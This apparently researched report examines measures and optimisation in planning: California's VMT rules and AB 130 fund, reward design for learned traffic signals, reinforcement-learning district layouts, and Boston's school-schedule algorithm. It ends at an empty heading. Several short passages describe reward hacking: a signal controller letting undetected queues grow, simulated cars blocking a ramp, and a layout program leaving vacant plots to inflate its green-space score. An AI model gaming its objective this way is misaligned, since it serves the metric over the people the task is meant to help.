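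Rural builders have a different complaint. Nossaman's *CEQA Reform is Here*, a law firm's commentary, points out that homes far from jobs and transit generally involve long drives, and that a single developer can't pay for a regional bus network. In 2023 the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 768* declared an intent to create a separate transport test for rural areas. The state's advice already allows rural counties outside the metropolitan planning regions to set thresholds case by case, and an agency can approve a harmful project if it finds that the benefits outweigh the harm. Residents of these homes do drive further, so the measure isn't really wrong about them. The dispute is over how much extra driving the state should accept in exchange for housing.

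In 2025, Assembly Bill 130 gave builders another way to comply by creating a fund that accepts payments for excess driving and spends the money on affordable housing in places where people drive less. Snell & Wilmer's *California Issues Final Guidance for AB 130's Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026) explains the price. The state assumes that a market-rate home generates 6.21 car trips a day and an affordable one 4.81, and multiplies each figure by an average trip length. In one part of Southern California, the difference is 14.5 miles a day. The state expects the fund to contribute 15% of the cost of an affordable home, which is $102,300 there. Dividing this by 14.5 and adding 3% for administration gives a one-time price of $7,267 for each daily mile. If the occupants of a new house drive ten miles a day more than the threshold, offsetting all of the excess would cost $72,670.

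The price depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. In *AB 130 Statewide Vehicle Miles Traveled (VMT) Mitigation Program Guidance*, the planning office, now the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation (2026), assumes that a developer would have built market-rate housing on the same site. Critics wanted it to compare the new tenants with lower-income residents elsewhere in the region, because they argued that the programme mainly moves such people closer to transit. The office replied that other people move into the tenants' old homes, so counting only the moves would miss the effect of building more housing.

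That is a fair point against the critics' method, but it also weakens the office's own. The wealthier households that would have lived on the site will live somewhere else, possibly further out, and the formula gives credit for their absence without including the driving they do there. The state plans to revise the method at least every three years and to monitor the housing it funds, which may show whether the credits are too generous.

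Road builders can use the fund too. SSTI's *California will let agencies pay for housing to offset increased driving* (2025) presents this as a chance to both pay for affordable homes and offset the emissions from highway expansions. But an agency can also widen a road, knowing that people will drive more, and still reduce the calculated harm to an acceptable level. If the housing saves fewer miles than the formula predicts, some of the extra driving will not be offset.

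### The courts and the ballot

An agency needs evidence before it can assume that a project causes little driving. San Diego County had exempted small projects and projects in "infill areas", places already partly built up, from VMT analysis. CEQA Developments' *Fourth District Invalidates San Diego County's Infill and Small Project VMT Screening* (2025) reports that an appeal court struck down both exemptions in March 2025 because no substantial evidence supported them. The county had taken its small-project limit, 110 trips a day, from state advice. The state had derived that number from an unrelated exemption for building extensions of up to 10,000 square feet, which typically generate 110 to 124 trips a day if they are offices. The limit was therefore a convenient cutoff, not an estimate of how much driving the climate targets allow.

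California's Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The county removed both exemptions in January 2026 (San Diego County Board of Supervisors, *Minute Order No. 6*, 2026). Its staff expected most pending projects to go ahead anyway, because they fitted the county's general plan and qualified for a different exemption.

The payment programme began in mid-2026, after the state published final guidance on 30 June. Allen Matkins' *Final Guidance Issued for AB 130 Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026) notes that only publicly funded projects can use it at first. The state calls the programme optional. Snell & Wilmer doubts that it will stay optional, since CEQA requires agencies to adopt all feasible measures against significant harm, and a fund that anyone can pay into looks feasible. Builders sponsored a bill that would let an agency require a payment only if it cost no more than the alternatives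 and the state had confirmed that the programme reduced driving. Housing and environmental groups objected that the cheapest measure may not last as long as an apartment building beside a station.

Thirteen years after the reform, California had a better measure of driving but still no agreement on how much driving to accept. In November 2026 voters rejected Proposition 45, a wider change to the law that would have set deadlines for environmental reviews and lawsuits (Reyes-Velarde, 2026, *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape*). Even groups that campaign for more housing had split over it. They agreed that homes were needed but disagreed about where to put them (Christopher, 2026, *Why are pro-housing groups split on Proposition 45?*). Max Dubler of California YIMBY, which stayed neutral, wrote that the central question was "how you feel about sprawl".

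### What a learned traffic signal maximises

Delay remains in daily use outside environmental review. ITE (2021), a professional body for transport engineers, notes in its guide to the reform that level of service is still useful for jobs such as setting signal timings. Signal timing is also a popular test problem for reinforcement learning. The program trains in a simulator, where it receives counts of the vehicles on each approach to a junction, chooses which approach gets a green light for the next few seconds, and receives a reward.

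The simplest reward is the negative of the number of queuing vehicles, so shorter queues score higher. Adding up the queue length every second gives the total time vehicles spend waiting, so this reward is another way of measuring average delay. One car waiting 60 seconds lowers the reward as much as six cars waiting 10 seconds each. A program that maximises the reward may therefore leave a single car on a side street for a very long time if letting it out would stop a steady stream of traffic on the main road.

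Some developers use waiting time instead. In one common version, the penalty each second is the sum of how long every queuing vehicle has waited so far. The car that waits 60 seconds then adds 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 points, while the six cars that wait 10 seconds add 55 each, or 330 together. This protects the driver on the side street but raises the average delay somewhat.

Both rewards can lead a controller to send cars into a road that is already full. Pressure avoids this by subtracting the vehicles on the road ahead from the vehicles waiting to enter it. Suppose ten cars are waiting to go north, where nine cars already fill the next block, and six are waiting to go east, where the road is empty. The pressure is 1 for north and 6 for east, so east gets the green light even though its queue is shorter. A controller trained to keep pressure low spreads traffic over the network, and it needs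 data only from the roads that meet at its junction.

All these rewards depend on what the sensors can detect. If a detector covers only the last 50 metres of a road, a 300-metre queue counts the same as a 50-metre one. The program could improve its score by letting one long queue grow while keeping the others short. Simulated cars trained to keep traffic fast have similarly learned to block a motorway ramp.

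The benefits reported from trials on real streets have mostly been to drivers. In 2012 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Surtrac plans signal timings from moment to moment rather than learning them by trial and error. In timed test drives, it cut travel times by about a quarter and waiting by about 40%. Google's Green Light uses driving data from its maps to suggest new timings to city engineers. In 2023 Google reported early figures of up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. Like the travel-time figure from Barcelona, these are maximums rather than typical gains.

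The improvement in Pittsburgh was large, and shorter queues are worth having. But test drives don't show how long people waited to cross the road, or whether a full bus was delayed less than a car carrying only its driver. They also can't show whether the faster streets attracted more traffic over the following years, as widened roads have done. California's planning office advises that changes to signal timing generally don't need to be analyzed for this effect. That is probably right for a single junction, where the gain is a few seconds, but less clearly right for a system that speeds up traffic across a whole city.

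### One bus and sixty cars

Many cities give buses priority by holding a green light until an approaching bus has passed. Suppose this saves a bus with 60 riders 30 seconds, and delays 60 cars on the cross street by 2 seconds each. The cars carry 1.2 people on average.

| | Saved on the bus | Lost in the cars | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-seconds | 1 × 30 = 30 | 60 × 2 = 120 | −90 |
| Person-seconds | 60 × 30 = 1,800 | 60 × 1.2 × 2 = 144 | +1,656 |

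Even with the same streets, sensors and training method, a controller rewarded for reducing vehicle delay would learn to refuse the bus priority, while one rewarded for reducing people's delay would learn to grant it. If the reward counts people's delay, the bus needs only five riders to justify priority, since saving them 30 seconds each outweighs the 144 seconds lost by people in the cars. If it counts vehicle delay, the number of riders makes no difference, and priority is worthwhile only when it delays fewer than 15 cars.

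Counting people is a clear improvement if the city's goal is to move people, and many buses already have equipment that counts passengers. But the city still has to choose who should wait. Suppose making one pedestrian stand at the kerb for another 40 seconds would save one second for each of the same 60 cars. The drivers and passengers would save 72 seconds in total, so counting people favours the cars. A council that wants people to walk may decide the pedestrian should go first, but it would have to add that preference to the reward.

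## Neighbourhood layouts designed by reinforcement learning

Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to decisions that last for decades, such as where to put a district's schools, clinics, offices and parks. A program that controls a traffic signal, by contrast, makes a small decision every few seconds, and a mistake delays people by a minute or two. Much of the work on district layouts builds on a system from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained the system on maps of two real districts and compared its plans with those of professional planners.

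The researchers aimed for a 15-minute city, in which residents can reach everyday services within a quarter of an hour on foot or by bicycle. They blamed planning around the car for congestion, pollution and unequal access to schools and medical care, and presented the 15-minute city as an alternative. The two districts, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each cover about four square kilometres. The researchers kept the existing roads and housing, cleared most of the other land on the map, and had the program fill it again.

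### A district as a graph

City blocks vary in shape, unlike the squares of a Go board, so the researchers turned the map into a graph, a network of nodes joined by edges. Each plot of land, junction, and stretch of road or plot boundary becomes a node that stores its type, position and size. An edge joins two nodes if the things they represent touch on the ground. The graph can represent irregular plots as easily as square ones.

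The program places one facility at a time. If the next item is a school, it chooses among all the edges that join a vacant plot to a junction, each of which marks a corner where a school could stand. It then uses a set of rules to cut a suitable piece out of the vacant plot at that corner. Placing the school adds new nodes and edges to the graph, and the program moves on to the next item. A complete plan can take 100 steps, with some 4,000 edges to choose from at each, which allows about 4,000^100 sequences, too many for any computer to try.

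Two neural networks narrow the search. Both use descriptions of each node that include its surroundings, so a vacant plot next to a school is described differently from one next to a factory. The policy network gives every available edge a probability, and the program samples its next move from these probabilities. The value network predicts the final reward from the whole unfinished plan.

The value network is useful because the program receives no reward until it has placed everything. Suppose that after 40 steps the value network predicts a final reward of 1.9, and the finished plan earns 2.1. The choice made at the next step was probably better than average, so training makes the program slightly more likely to repeat it in similar situations. Early in training, the program put facilities of the same type next to each other. After several hundred rounds, it had learned to spread them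 out. Training took two to three days on one graphics card and covered more than a million plans.

Using the graph improved access to services. In Huilongguan, the full system scored 0.71 out of 1 on this measure, while a version that ignored which plots were neighbours scored 0.63. A genetic algorithm, an older method that repeatedly mutates and recombines its best attempts, scored 0.57.

### What people decided in advance

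The program chooses only where things go. People have already decided what to build, in what order, and what shape each plot should have. Hospitals come first, then schools, clinics and recreation, because these depend most on the roads and the best corners get used up. Any new housing follows, then parks, offices and businesses. Any leftover land becomes open space.

The researchers also set the number of facilities. One of their examples requires housing on 60% of the land, parks on 15%, four schools, a hospital, three clinics, and a few offices, shops and recreation sites. Each school must have at least 10,000 square metres. Training discards any plan that misses a requirement.

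These restrictions are sensible, and the search would probably have failed without them, but they fix in advance much of what a council would argue about. In Huilongguan, about 30% of housing blocks were close enough to a given service when there were two of each facility, and 55% were when there were four. Someone has to pay for the extra schools and clinics, and the supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* notes that some facilities may be underused if a district has too many.

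### The reward

The reward has two parts. The first, Service, covers education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment. A home has access to medical care if a hospital or clinic stands less than 500 metres away in a straight line, and to work if an office does. For each housing zone,

Service of the zone = (number of the five services within 500 m) / 5

and the district's Service score is the average over all its housing zones. The second part concerns green space:

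Ecology = (housing area within 300 m of a park or open space) / (total housing area)

The program maximises a weighted sum of the two:

Land-use reward = α × Service + Ecology

The researchers choose the weight α. If it is 2, a gain of 0.05 in Service offsets a loss of 0.10 in Ecology, so the program will remove nearby green space from almost a tenth of the housing land for that gain. One demonstration produced two plans, neither more correct than the other. With α = 2 and extra facilities, the plan scored 0.71 for Service and 0.60 for Ecology. With α = 0.5 and extra parks, it scored 0.43 and 0.89.

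Now take a district with four housing zones. Four zones and five services make 20 pairs, and each pair is worth 1/20, or 0.05. Suppose one zone's nearest school is 510 metres away, and another zone's nearest clinic is 2,000 metres away. At a walking speed of 5 km/h, moving each of them closer has these effects, provided that no other zone loses access:

| Change | Walk saved each way | Change in Service |
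|---|---|---|
| School moves from 510 m to 490 m | 14 seconds | +0.05 |
| Clinic moves from 2,000 m to 600 m | 17 minutes | 0 |

Only the first change increases the program's reward. The service measure also gives a zone of 200 people the same weight as a zone of 5,000, and a full school the same weight as one with places available.

The 500-metre limit is stricter than the name "15-minute city" implies. At 5 km/h, a person walks 1,250 metres in 15 minutes and 500 metres in six. Even if winding streets made the real route twice as long, the walk would take only 12 minutes. A strict limit may well suit small children and old people better. It is also part of the reason the program learned to scatter facilities. In a square district of four square kilometres, a single school in the middle is within 1,250 metres of 97% of the land, so under a 1,250-metre limit almost any central layout would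 score well.

The Ecology score counts open space as much as a park, and any leftover land becomes open space. When the researchers reduced the weight on Service, the program learned to leave vacant plots all over the district, which raised Ecology. The plots would get the same score whether they became small gardens, which would please many people, or fenced-off lots, so this might be good planning or reward hacking.

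### Eight planners, scored by the same formula

Eight professional planners from Britain and China, with 3 to 13 years of experience, planned both districts from the same starting maps and requirements. The researchers scored everyone's plans for Service and Ecology.

| | Huilongguan: Service | Huilongguan: Ecology | Dahongmen: Service | Dahongmen: Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the planners | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
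| Best planner on that measure | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| The system | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In Huilongguan, the system tied with the best of the eight planners on Service and beat all eight on Ecology. In Dahongmen, it beat all eight on both.

Two of the published percentages are misleading. The main paper reports the system's lead over the average planner on Service in Dahongmen as 15.38%, but that is its lead over the best planner on Ecology. The supplement gives the correct figure, 19.52%. For Huilongguan, the supplement lists a lead of 9.86%, calculated by dividing the gap by the system's own score. Dividing by the planners' average, as the other comparisons do, gives about 11%. Both errors understate the system's advantage, so they look accidental.

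The system is good at pursuing two measures at once. In Huilongguan, the human planner who matched it on Service scored only 0.40 on Ecology, and the one with the best Ecology score got 0.60 on Service. People find it hard to keep track of hundreds of distances while they draw.

The contest between the program and the planners was scored with the same formula the program had practised on more than a million times. Most research that compares experts with formulas instead judges both by an outcome that neither side chose. Zheng and colleagues do not report that the planners saw the formula. Some planners grouped similar facilities together, which Zheng and colleagues attribute in their supplement to traditional, centralised ideas about planning. That may be right, but shops also attract customers for one another, and a planner who grouped them for that reason would lose points.

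The system's lead was also small compared with the effect of adding facilities. On Service in Huilongguan, it beat the average planner by 0.07, while going from two of each facility to four raised access by about 0.25. A council that wanted more people to live near a clinic would achieve more by paying for more clinics than by improving the layout, although it could do both.

### What a hundred designers preferred

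The researchers also asked 100 designers with postgraduate-level training to choose between pairs of plans without knowing who or what had drawn them. This is better evidence, because the designers could use any standard they liked. They cast 340 of their 500 votes for the system's plans in Huilongguan, but split 251 to 249 in Dahongmen.

The plans in this test came from a second experiment, separate from the comparison with the eight planners. People first set out a concept for each district, such as a recreation centre at one spot or a band of shops and offices along a line. The researchers then retrained the program with an added reward for following the concept. Five professional designers drew plans from the same concepts, and the test paired these with plans from the five best saved versions of the program. The program's plans that people voted on therefore combined human concepts with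 machine layouts.

The supplement gives formula scores for these plans as well, and averaging them produces a surprising result:

| | Service | Ecology | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huilongguan, designers | 0.67 | 0.52 | 160 |
| Huilongguan, system | 0.64 | 0.76 | 340 |
| Dahongmen, designers | 0.54 | 0.67 | about 250 |
| Dahongmen, system | 0.61 | 0.80 | about 250 |

The system's plans scored higher on both measures in Dahongmen, but the voters were indifferent. In Huilongguan, its plans scored slightly lower on Service but won the vote easily. If Service captured much of what designers look for in a plan, the system's plans should have done better with voters in Dahongmen than in Huilongguan. The Huilongguan voters may have liked the system's plans because they were greener, or for something the formula doesn't measure.

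Ten pairs are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Much of the system's lead in Huilongguan comes from two of the five pairs there, in which it won 76 and 85 of the 100 votes. It won 60% of the votes on the other three. All 100 people voted on the same five pairs, so the 500 votes are evidence about only five pairs of plans.

The test supports the modest claim that a planner can sketch a concept, leave the detailed layout to the program, and get a plan that other designers like about as much as one drawn by hand, or more. This saves the planner work, but in the test it was slower overall. The program had to train for about two days to follow the concepts before it could produce a plan in under a second, while the five designers each took between 53 and 105 minutes. The program might be faster on a full planning task, which Zheng and colleagues say takes several weeks of revisions.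 The voters saw only drawings. Nobody asked the residents of Huilongguan or Dahongmen, and nobody could ask what living in the planned neighbourhoods is like, because they haven't been built.

### Rules, owners and rents

Working planners follow hundreds of rules, for example that shops should be near subway stations and that a school's plot must be wide enough for a playground. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored most of these rules, along with land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification. They describe the system as an assistant and say it can't replace planners.

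The researchers argue that their program could handle the missing rules, and they tested one. The program had put some schools beside hospitals and clinics, which planners avoid to protect pupils' health. The researchers blocked those locations and trained the program a little more. Its Service score rose from 0.639 to 0.640 and its Ecology score from 0.715 to 0.749.

This works for any rule about which plots are allowed. It would work for land ownership if the planners knew which owners refused to sell. It doesn't work for gentrification, which happens after the plan is finished. If higher rents near a new park force families out, the Ecology score stays the same, because it measures the housing regardless of who lives there.

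The authors suggest connecting the program to a simulator of the whole city, so that it could learn from predicted effects. They consider it "nearly impossible" to judge a city-wide plan by a few static measures. A simulator might help with traffic, which engineers can predict fairly well. To simulate rents, its developers would have to predict who would move, and the program would exploit any mistakes in their predictions.

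### Is the 15-minute city a good goal?

A high Service score matters little if the 15-minute city is the wrong goal. *AI improves the design of urban communities* (Santi, 2023), a commentary in the same journal, cites the economist Edward Glaeser's essay *The 15-minute city is a dead end*. Glaeser holds that cities must be places of opportunity for everyone. A city gives a poor family access to jobs, schools and people far beyond its own neighbourhood, but a district that tries to meet every need locally may leave that family stuck in a poor part of town.

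Supporters reply that a nearby clinic doesn't stop anyone from taking a train to work, and that short distances most help people who have no car. The 15-minute city is an idea about where services are, and it doesn't limit travel. Some protesters have gone further than Glaeser and mistakenly claimed that it would confine residents to their own district.

Glaeser's objection is stronger for some of the five services than for others. Most people are happy with the nearest grocery or pharmacy, so the distance to it is a good proxy for what they want. But hardly anyone works in the nearest office, and the formula treats a household's need for work as met if any office is within 500 metres. A district could therefore get the maximum score for work even if all its residents commute for an hour. Schools fall in between, since some families use the nearest one and others don't.

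A better proxy for access to work would be the number of jobs residents can reach in, say, 45 minutes by public transport. That number depends mostly on trains and buses outside the district, which the program cannot change. So the 15-minute city seems a reasonable goal for errands but a poor one for careers, and the formula averages access to both.

### Later systems and how they are scored

Researchers can give this kind of program a different goal by changing little more than the reward formula. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) describes an approach that several studies share, in which a program shifts land between uses, cell by cell, to raise a reward. One earlier team rewarded lower carbon emissions and reported cuts of up to 15% in Hangzhou. The Malawi researchers used the same approach but rewarded the estimated value of what forests, wetlands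 and other ecosystems provide.

Some of the new rewards include factors that the Beijing experiment left out. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a system for planning the land around two Shanghai stations. Its reward combines density, a mix of uses, use of the transit system's capacity and the cost of rebuilding. Including the cost is a definite improvement, since the Beijing program could clear most of a district without penalty.

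In *Multi Objective Quantile Based Reinforcement Learning for Modern Urban Planning*, Pelcner, Marcolino and colleagues (2025) tried to represent conflicting interests when they trained programs to choose where new housing should go in the south-west of the United Kingdom. One interest was keeping housing away from bogs, mountains and heath, another was preserving woodland and farmland, and the third was building close to existing towns. The researchers fixed the weight of each interest in advance, giving either a third to each or a half to one and a quarter to each of the others. Their method matched or beat three rival algorithms when scored on these same three interests.

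With fixed weights, a council gets one plan for each set of weights and still has to decide which set is fair. Tracing the whole Pareto front, the set of plans where no interest can gain without another losing, would at least show what each interest gives up. The study leaves housing affordability, incomes and a trial with working planners to future research.

#### Simulated residents

In *Intelli-Planner*, Yong, Wang and Sun (2026) tried to include people's opinions in the reward by simulating them with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, instead of asking real people. The model graded each plan from poor to excellent in the roles of residents, developers and the government. The researchers averaged these grades into a "satisfaction" score and added it, with equal weight, to scores for service, ecology, economy and equity. They also used GPT-3.5 to set a target for each land use, based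 on population data and the style of district the planners wanted.

The equity score is based on a reasonable idea, but it can rise even when access gets worse for everyone. It computes e^(−gap/800) for schools and for hospitals, where the gap is the difference in metres between the longest and shortest distances from a home to one. A smaller gap gives a higher score. If a district has two housing areas, and its only hospital is 100 metres from one and 900 metres from the other, the gap is 800 and the score is 0.37. If the hospital is moved to a site 700 metres from the first area and 1,100 metres from the second, the gap falls to 400 and the score rises to 0.61, although everyone now lives farther from the hospital.

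The service score only partly guards against this. It falls by 0.10 because the first area no longer has a hospital within 500 metres. But the equity score, averaged over schools and hospitals, rises by 0.12, so the total still rises slightly unless another score falls.

The researchers tested the system on neighbourhoods in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, and compared its layouts with the real ones and with layouts that assigned land uses at random. The highest possible total is 5.

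| | Real layout | Random layout | Intelli-Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2.51 | 2.59 | 3.63 |
| Chicago | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.21 |
| Madrid | 3.21 | 3.58 | 4.08 |

In all three cities, layouts chosen at random scored higher than the neighbourhood people had built. Yong and colleagues suggest that planners designed the real neighbourhoods decades ago and that the designs may not fit current goals. That is possible, and the language model's targets certainly weren't the original planners' targets. A simpler explanation is that the score leaves out most of what makes a neighbourhood work, such as which uses suit which streets. If so, the system didn't achieve much by beating the real layout in Beijing by 45%.

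Satisfaction was the only one of the five scores on which the real layout beat the random one in every city, though the margins were small. The simulated residents may therefore have picked up on something the formulas don't measure, but they are still a proxy for real residents. In the University of Waikato's *AI could save councils time and money on urban planning* (2025), a researcher named Fu warns that language models can oversimplify an issue and hide disagreement. Averaging the grades also hides disagreement, since a plan that developers love and residents hate can get the same average as one that both find acceptable.

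#### Agents that can read the score

In *CityPlanner*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a folder containing a map, the planning rules and a program that scores plans. The model writes a plan, runs the scoring program, reads the result and tries again. They tested it on areas of Chinese cities, with separate tasks for land use, new roads and charging stations.

For land use, the score is 0.6 times the match with a required list of facilities, plus 0.3 times the share of demand that the plan serves, minus 0.2 times a measure of cost and any penalties. Serving all of the demand instead of none therefore adds 0.3, the same as providing all of the required facilities instead of half. No human planners took part in the comparison.

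CityPlanner scored 0.40 on small land-use tasks, 0.46 on medium ones and 0.45 on large ones. A conventional search method, which repeatedly rearranges a plan and keeps the changes that help, got the same scores to two decimal places. Reinforcement learning on a graph, the Beijing system's approach, scored between 0.21 and 0.29. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lower scores to limited training data. Their programs had about 1,500 training areas for each task, while the Beijing system generated over a million plans for a single district.

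The two studies therefore disagree about which search method is best, and the answer probably depends on how much training a planner can do. But when quite different methods reach the same score, a better search can add little, and improving the scoring formula is more useful.

In *Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI*, Yang, Li and Biljecki (2025) come close to this view. They argue that planning decisions reflect values, so a program that learns from past decisions will repeat past injustices. They want language models that check every rule and explain their reasoning to the public. But in their formal definition, the model still maximises a weighted sum of objectives such as equity and liveability, using weights that stakeholders supply. An explanation would make the choice of weights easier to see and challenge, but it wouldn't resolve stakeholders' disagreements about them.

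### What planning offices use AI for

Working planners seem to use AI mostly for more routine jobs. The American Planning Association's *Making Sense of Emerging Practice* introduces a database of more than 70 uses of AI in planning and local government. According to a review of over 100 studies, covered in Northeastern Global News' *AI is helping design cities. How should urban planners proceed?* (2026), planners are exploring AI to prevent floods, create pictures of future neighbourhoods and communicate with the public.

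In England, much of the work on AI in planning deals with paperwork. Digital Planning Directory's *AI in Planning Practice* (2026) reports that Extract, a government tool that helps councils get data out of planning documents, is now free to every local planning authority. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes a language model, supported by the housing ministry, that helps planners deal with responses to public consultations.

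RICS, a professional body for surveyors, reports in its *Land Journal* that applicants also use AI to write planning statements, heritage assessments and financial documents, and residents use it to write objections. If both groups can produce more pages with no extra effort, planning officers may need AI just to keep up with the reading.

Lauren Andres and Mike Raco, professors of planning at University College London, have examined how this works in practice in two recent studies, which draw on more than 60 interviews with planners and other built-environment professionals in England and on a comparison with Beijing. The Academy of Urbanism's *The Urbanism Hour* (2026), the announcement of a talk on the studies, describes a considerable gap between what governments and companies hope for and what happens in planning offices. Some tools create new burdens instead of removing old ones, and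 law, money and professional duties limit what planners can do with them. The studies' central question is whether planners are adapting AI to their work or changing their work to suit AI.

The housing ministry has been testing an AI prototype in England since May 2026 to help officers decide householder applications, which cover small projects such as extensions. According to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), the ministry aims to cut processing time from eight weeks to four and free planners for the cases that need them. A wider rollout could follow in 2027 if the evidence supports it.

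Processing time is reasonable to measure, because a family that wants to build a bedroom shouldn't have to wait two months for an answer. But it is also easy to reduce by approving doubtful applications or refusing incomplete ones without phoning the applicant. To find out whether faster decisions are still good, the ministry could have experienced officers decide a sample of the same applications without the tool, then check how often and why the decisions differ.

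## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

Boston came much closer to carrying out a computed plan than Beijing, where the layouts stayed on paper. In December 2017 Boston's school committee approved new start times for most of its public schools, and parents could look up their own children's times for the following autumn. They protested, and the district withdrew the plan about two weeks after the vote. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, tells the story in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). Three MIT researchers, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, had written the program that produced the schedule, as well as a school bus routing program that the district kept.

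### Fewer buses for the same service

Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review that Boston spent $120 million in 2016 to bus nearly 30,000 pupils to about 230 schools on 650 buses. Staff planned the routes by hand. In 2017 the district held a contest with $15,000 in prize money for programs that could plan routes and start times. A team from MIT won both parts of the contest.

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the routing program, which first assigns pupils to as few stops as it can within a limit on how far anyone has to walk. It then links the stops into trips that fit on a bus and keep every ride under a maximum length. Finally it chains trips together, because a bus that has dropped pupils at one school can collect pupils for another. The cheapest trips for a single school may be too long to fit into a chain, so the program prepares several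 sets of trips for each school and picks the sets that work best together. In simulated districts, preparing two sets per school instead of one cut the number of buses by 20%.

The program found routes for Boston that needed 530 buses. The district was cautious and removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes, though some rides may have become longer.

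In Rittel and Webber's terms, this was a fairly tame problem. Almost everyone would rather spend money on classrooms than on half-empty buses, as long as children don't have to walk or ride much further, and anyone could check the result by counting buses. The researchers made the limits on walking and riding fixed requirements, so the program could not eliminate a bus by keeping a six-year-old on board for two hours.

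### How one school's start time affects another's buses

Suppose three schools each need ten buses, and a bus can finish one school's trip and begin the next in less than an hour. If the schools start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses can serve all three. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 30. Boston's savings work out to about $100,000 a year per bus, so moving only the 7:30 school to 8:30 would cost roughly $1 million a year, unless another school took its place at 7:30.

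That is why the district couldn't start every school at 8:30, although parents and staff generally preferred times between 8:00 and 8:30. It is also why later starts for teenagers meant earlier starts for other students.

Working out full bus routes for every possible schedule would take far too long, so the researchers used a proxy for the number of buses. For any two trips, the program looks at the gap between the end of one and the start of the other. If the gap is g minutes and the longest useful gap is T, the pair adds a cost of

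−(1 − g/T)

as long as g is less than T and one bus can manage both trips. With T at 30 minutes, a pair with no gap adds −1, a pair with a 15-minute gap adds −0.5, and a pair with a longer gap than 30 minutes adds nothing. The program looks for start times that make the total as low as possible.

At first, optimising this proxy left too few schools at the early and late ends of the morning, which increased the number of buses. The researchers could detect this because they had a way to compute the routes and count the buses that a schedule needed. They added a term that rewarded spreading the start times out. For Boston, the revised method found start times that required only 450 buses, 15% fewer than with better routes alone.

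### What the district asked for

The researchers had no comparable way to check whether families would be happy. In 2016 the district asked parents and staff to score every start time between 7:00 and 9:30 from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's answers so that their favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0. This stopped people from gaining influence by giving extreme scores, but also treated a parent with a mild preference the same as one who would lose a job over the wrong start time.

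Survey responses differed widely within every school, and the district concluded that raising the average score wasn't a very meaningful aim. It turned to broader goals from its public meetings, which it wanted to pursue fairly: having more high school students start after 8:00 and fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00, giving priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and putting savings on buses into classrooms.

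The program combined these aims and the cost of transport in a weighted sum, much as the Beijing program combined Service and Ecology, and the team tried tens of thousands of trade-offs. A high weight on teenagers' sleep moves high schools out of the earliest slot. If transport cost also has a high weight, the program has to fill that slot with other schools. In Boston these were mostly elementary schools, so the program could give seven-year-olds a 7:15 start without anyone explicitly deciding that it should.

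The goal for young children was also loosely specified. The district wanted fewer of them to finish school after 4:00. Moving a school's finish time from 4:10 to 1:15 reduces that number as much as moving it to 3:10, although the two times are very different for parents.

The method could have included a penalty for changing a school's start time, and officials could have chosen how the penalty grew with the size of the change. Bertsimas and colleagues list limiting such changes first among the extra aims they explored with the district. But according to The Regulatory Review, school administrators told the committee that other goals had taken priority over "minimizing overall change in the system". If the objective includes no penalty for change, moving a school's start time by two hours scores no worse than leaving it alone.

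### Who would have moved

The plan gave new start times to 105 of the city's 125 schools. The office of Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, counted 17 elementary schools that would move by two hours or more, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (Boston.com, 2017). Some would go from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m.

The old times were plainly unfair. Bertsimas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and how late its elementary schools started, and poorer high school students were more likely to have the earliest starts. WGBH's *parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) gives the district's figures by race for elementary pupils who started before 8:00. Combined with the other published figures, they show who stood to gain and lose:

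| | Old times | New plan |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White pupils of all ages starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% | about 54% |
| White elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 10% | just under half |
| Black elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 31% | just under half |
| Latino elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | 27% | just under half |

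Goodman describes the plan as substantially improving start times for every racial group, since about 54% of each would start between 8:00 and 9:00. QUEST, a parents' group, objects in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times*, its comment on the district's equity analysis, that every group would lose starts in that hour, and asks whether a plan that "equitably distributes hardship" is a good one. The two descriptions probably differ because the plan moved high schools into this popular hour, which helped families with teenagers, but moved many elementary schools out of it, which often hurt families with small children.

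Among elementary pupils, the racial gap in early starts nearly closed because early starts became more common for everyone, and much more common for White pupils. Intelli-Planner's equity score could also rise while everyone's walk to hospital got longer. The MIT method can include an equity term, the squared difference between two groups' average costs. If those averages rise from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.6 each, the term falls from 0.09 to zero. That term may not have produced Boston's result, since the superintendent, Tommy Chang, told parents that the plan was more balanced because the schedulers had not used race as a factor.

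### Why the plan failed

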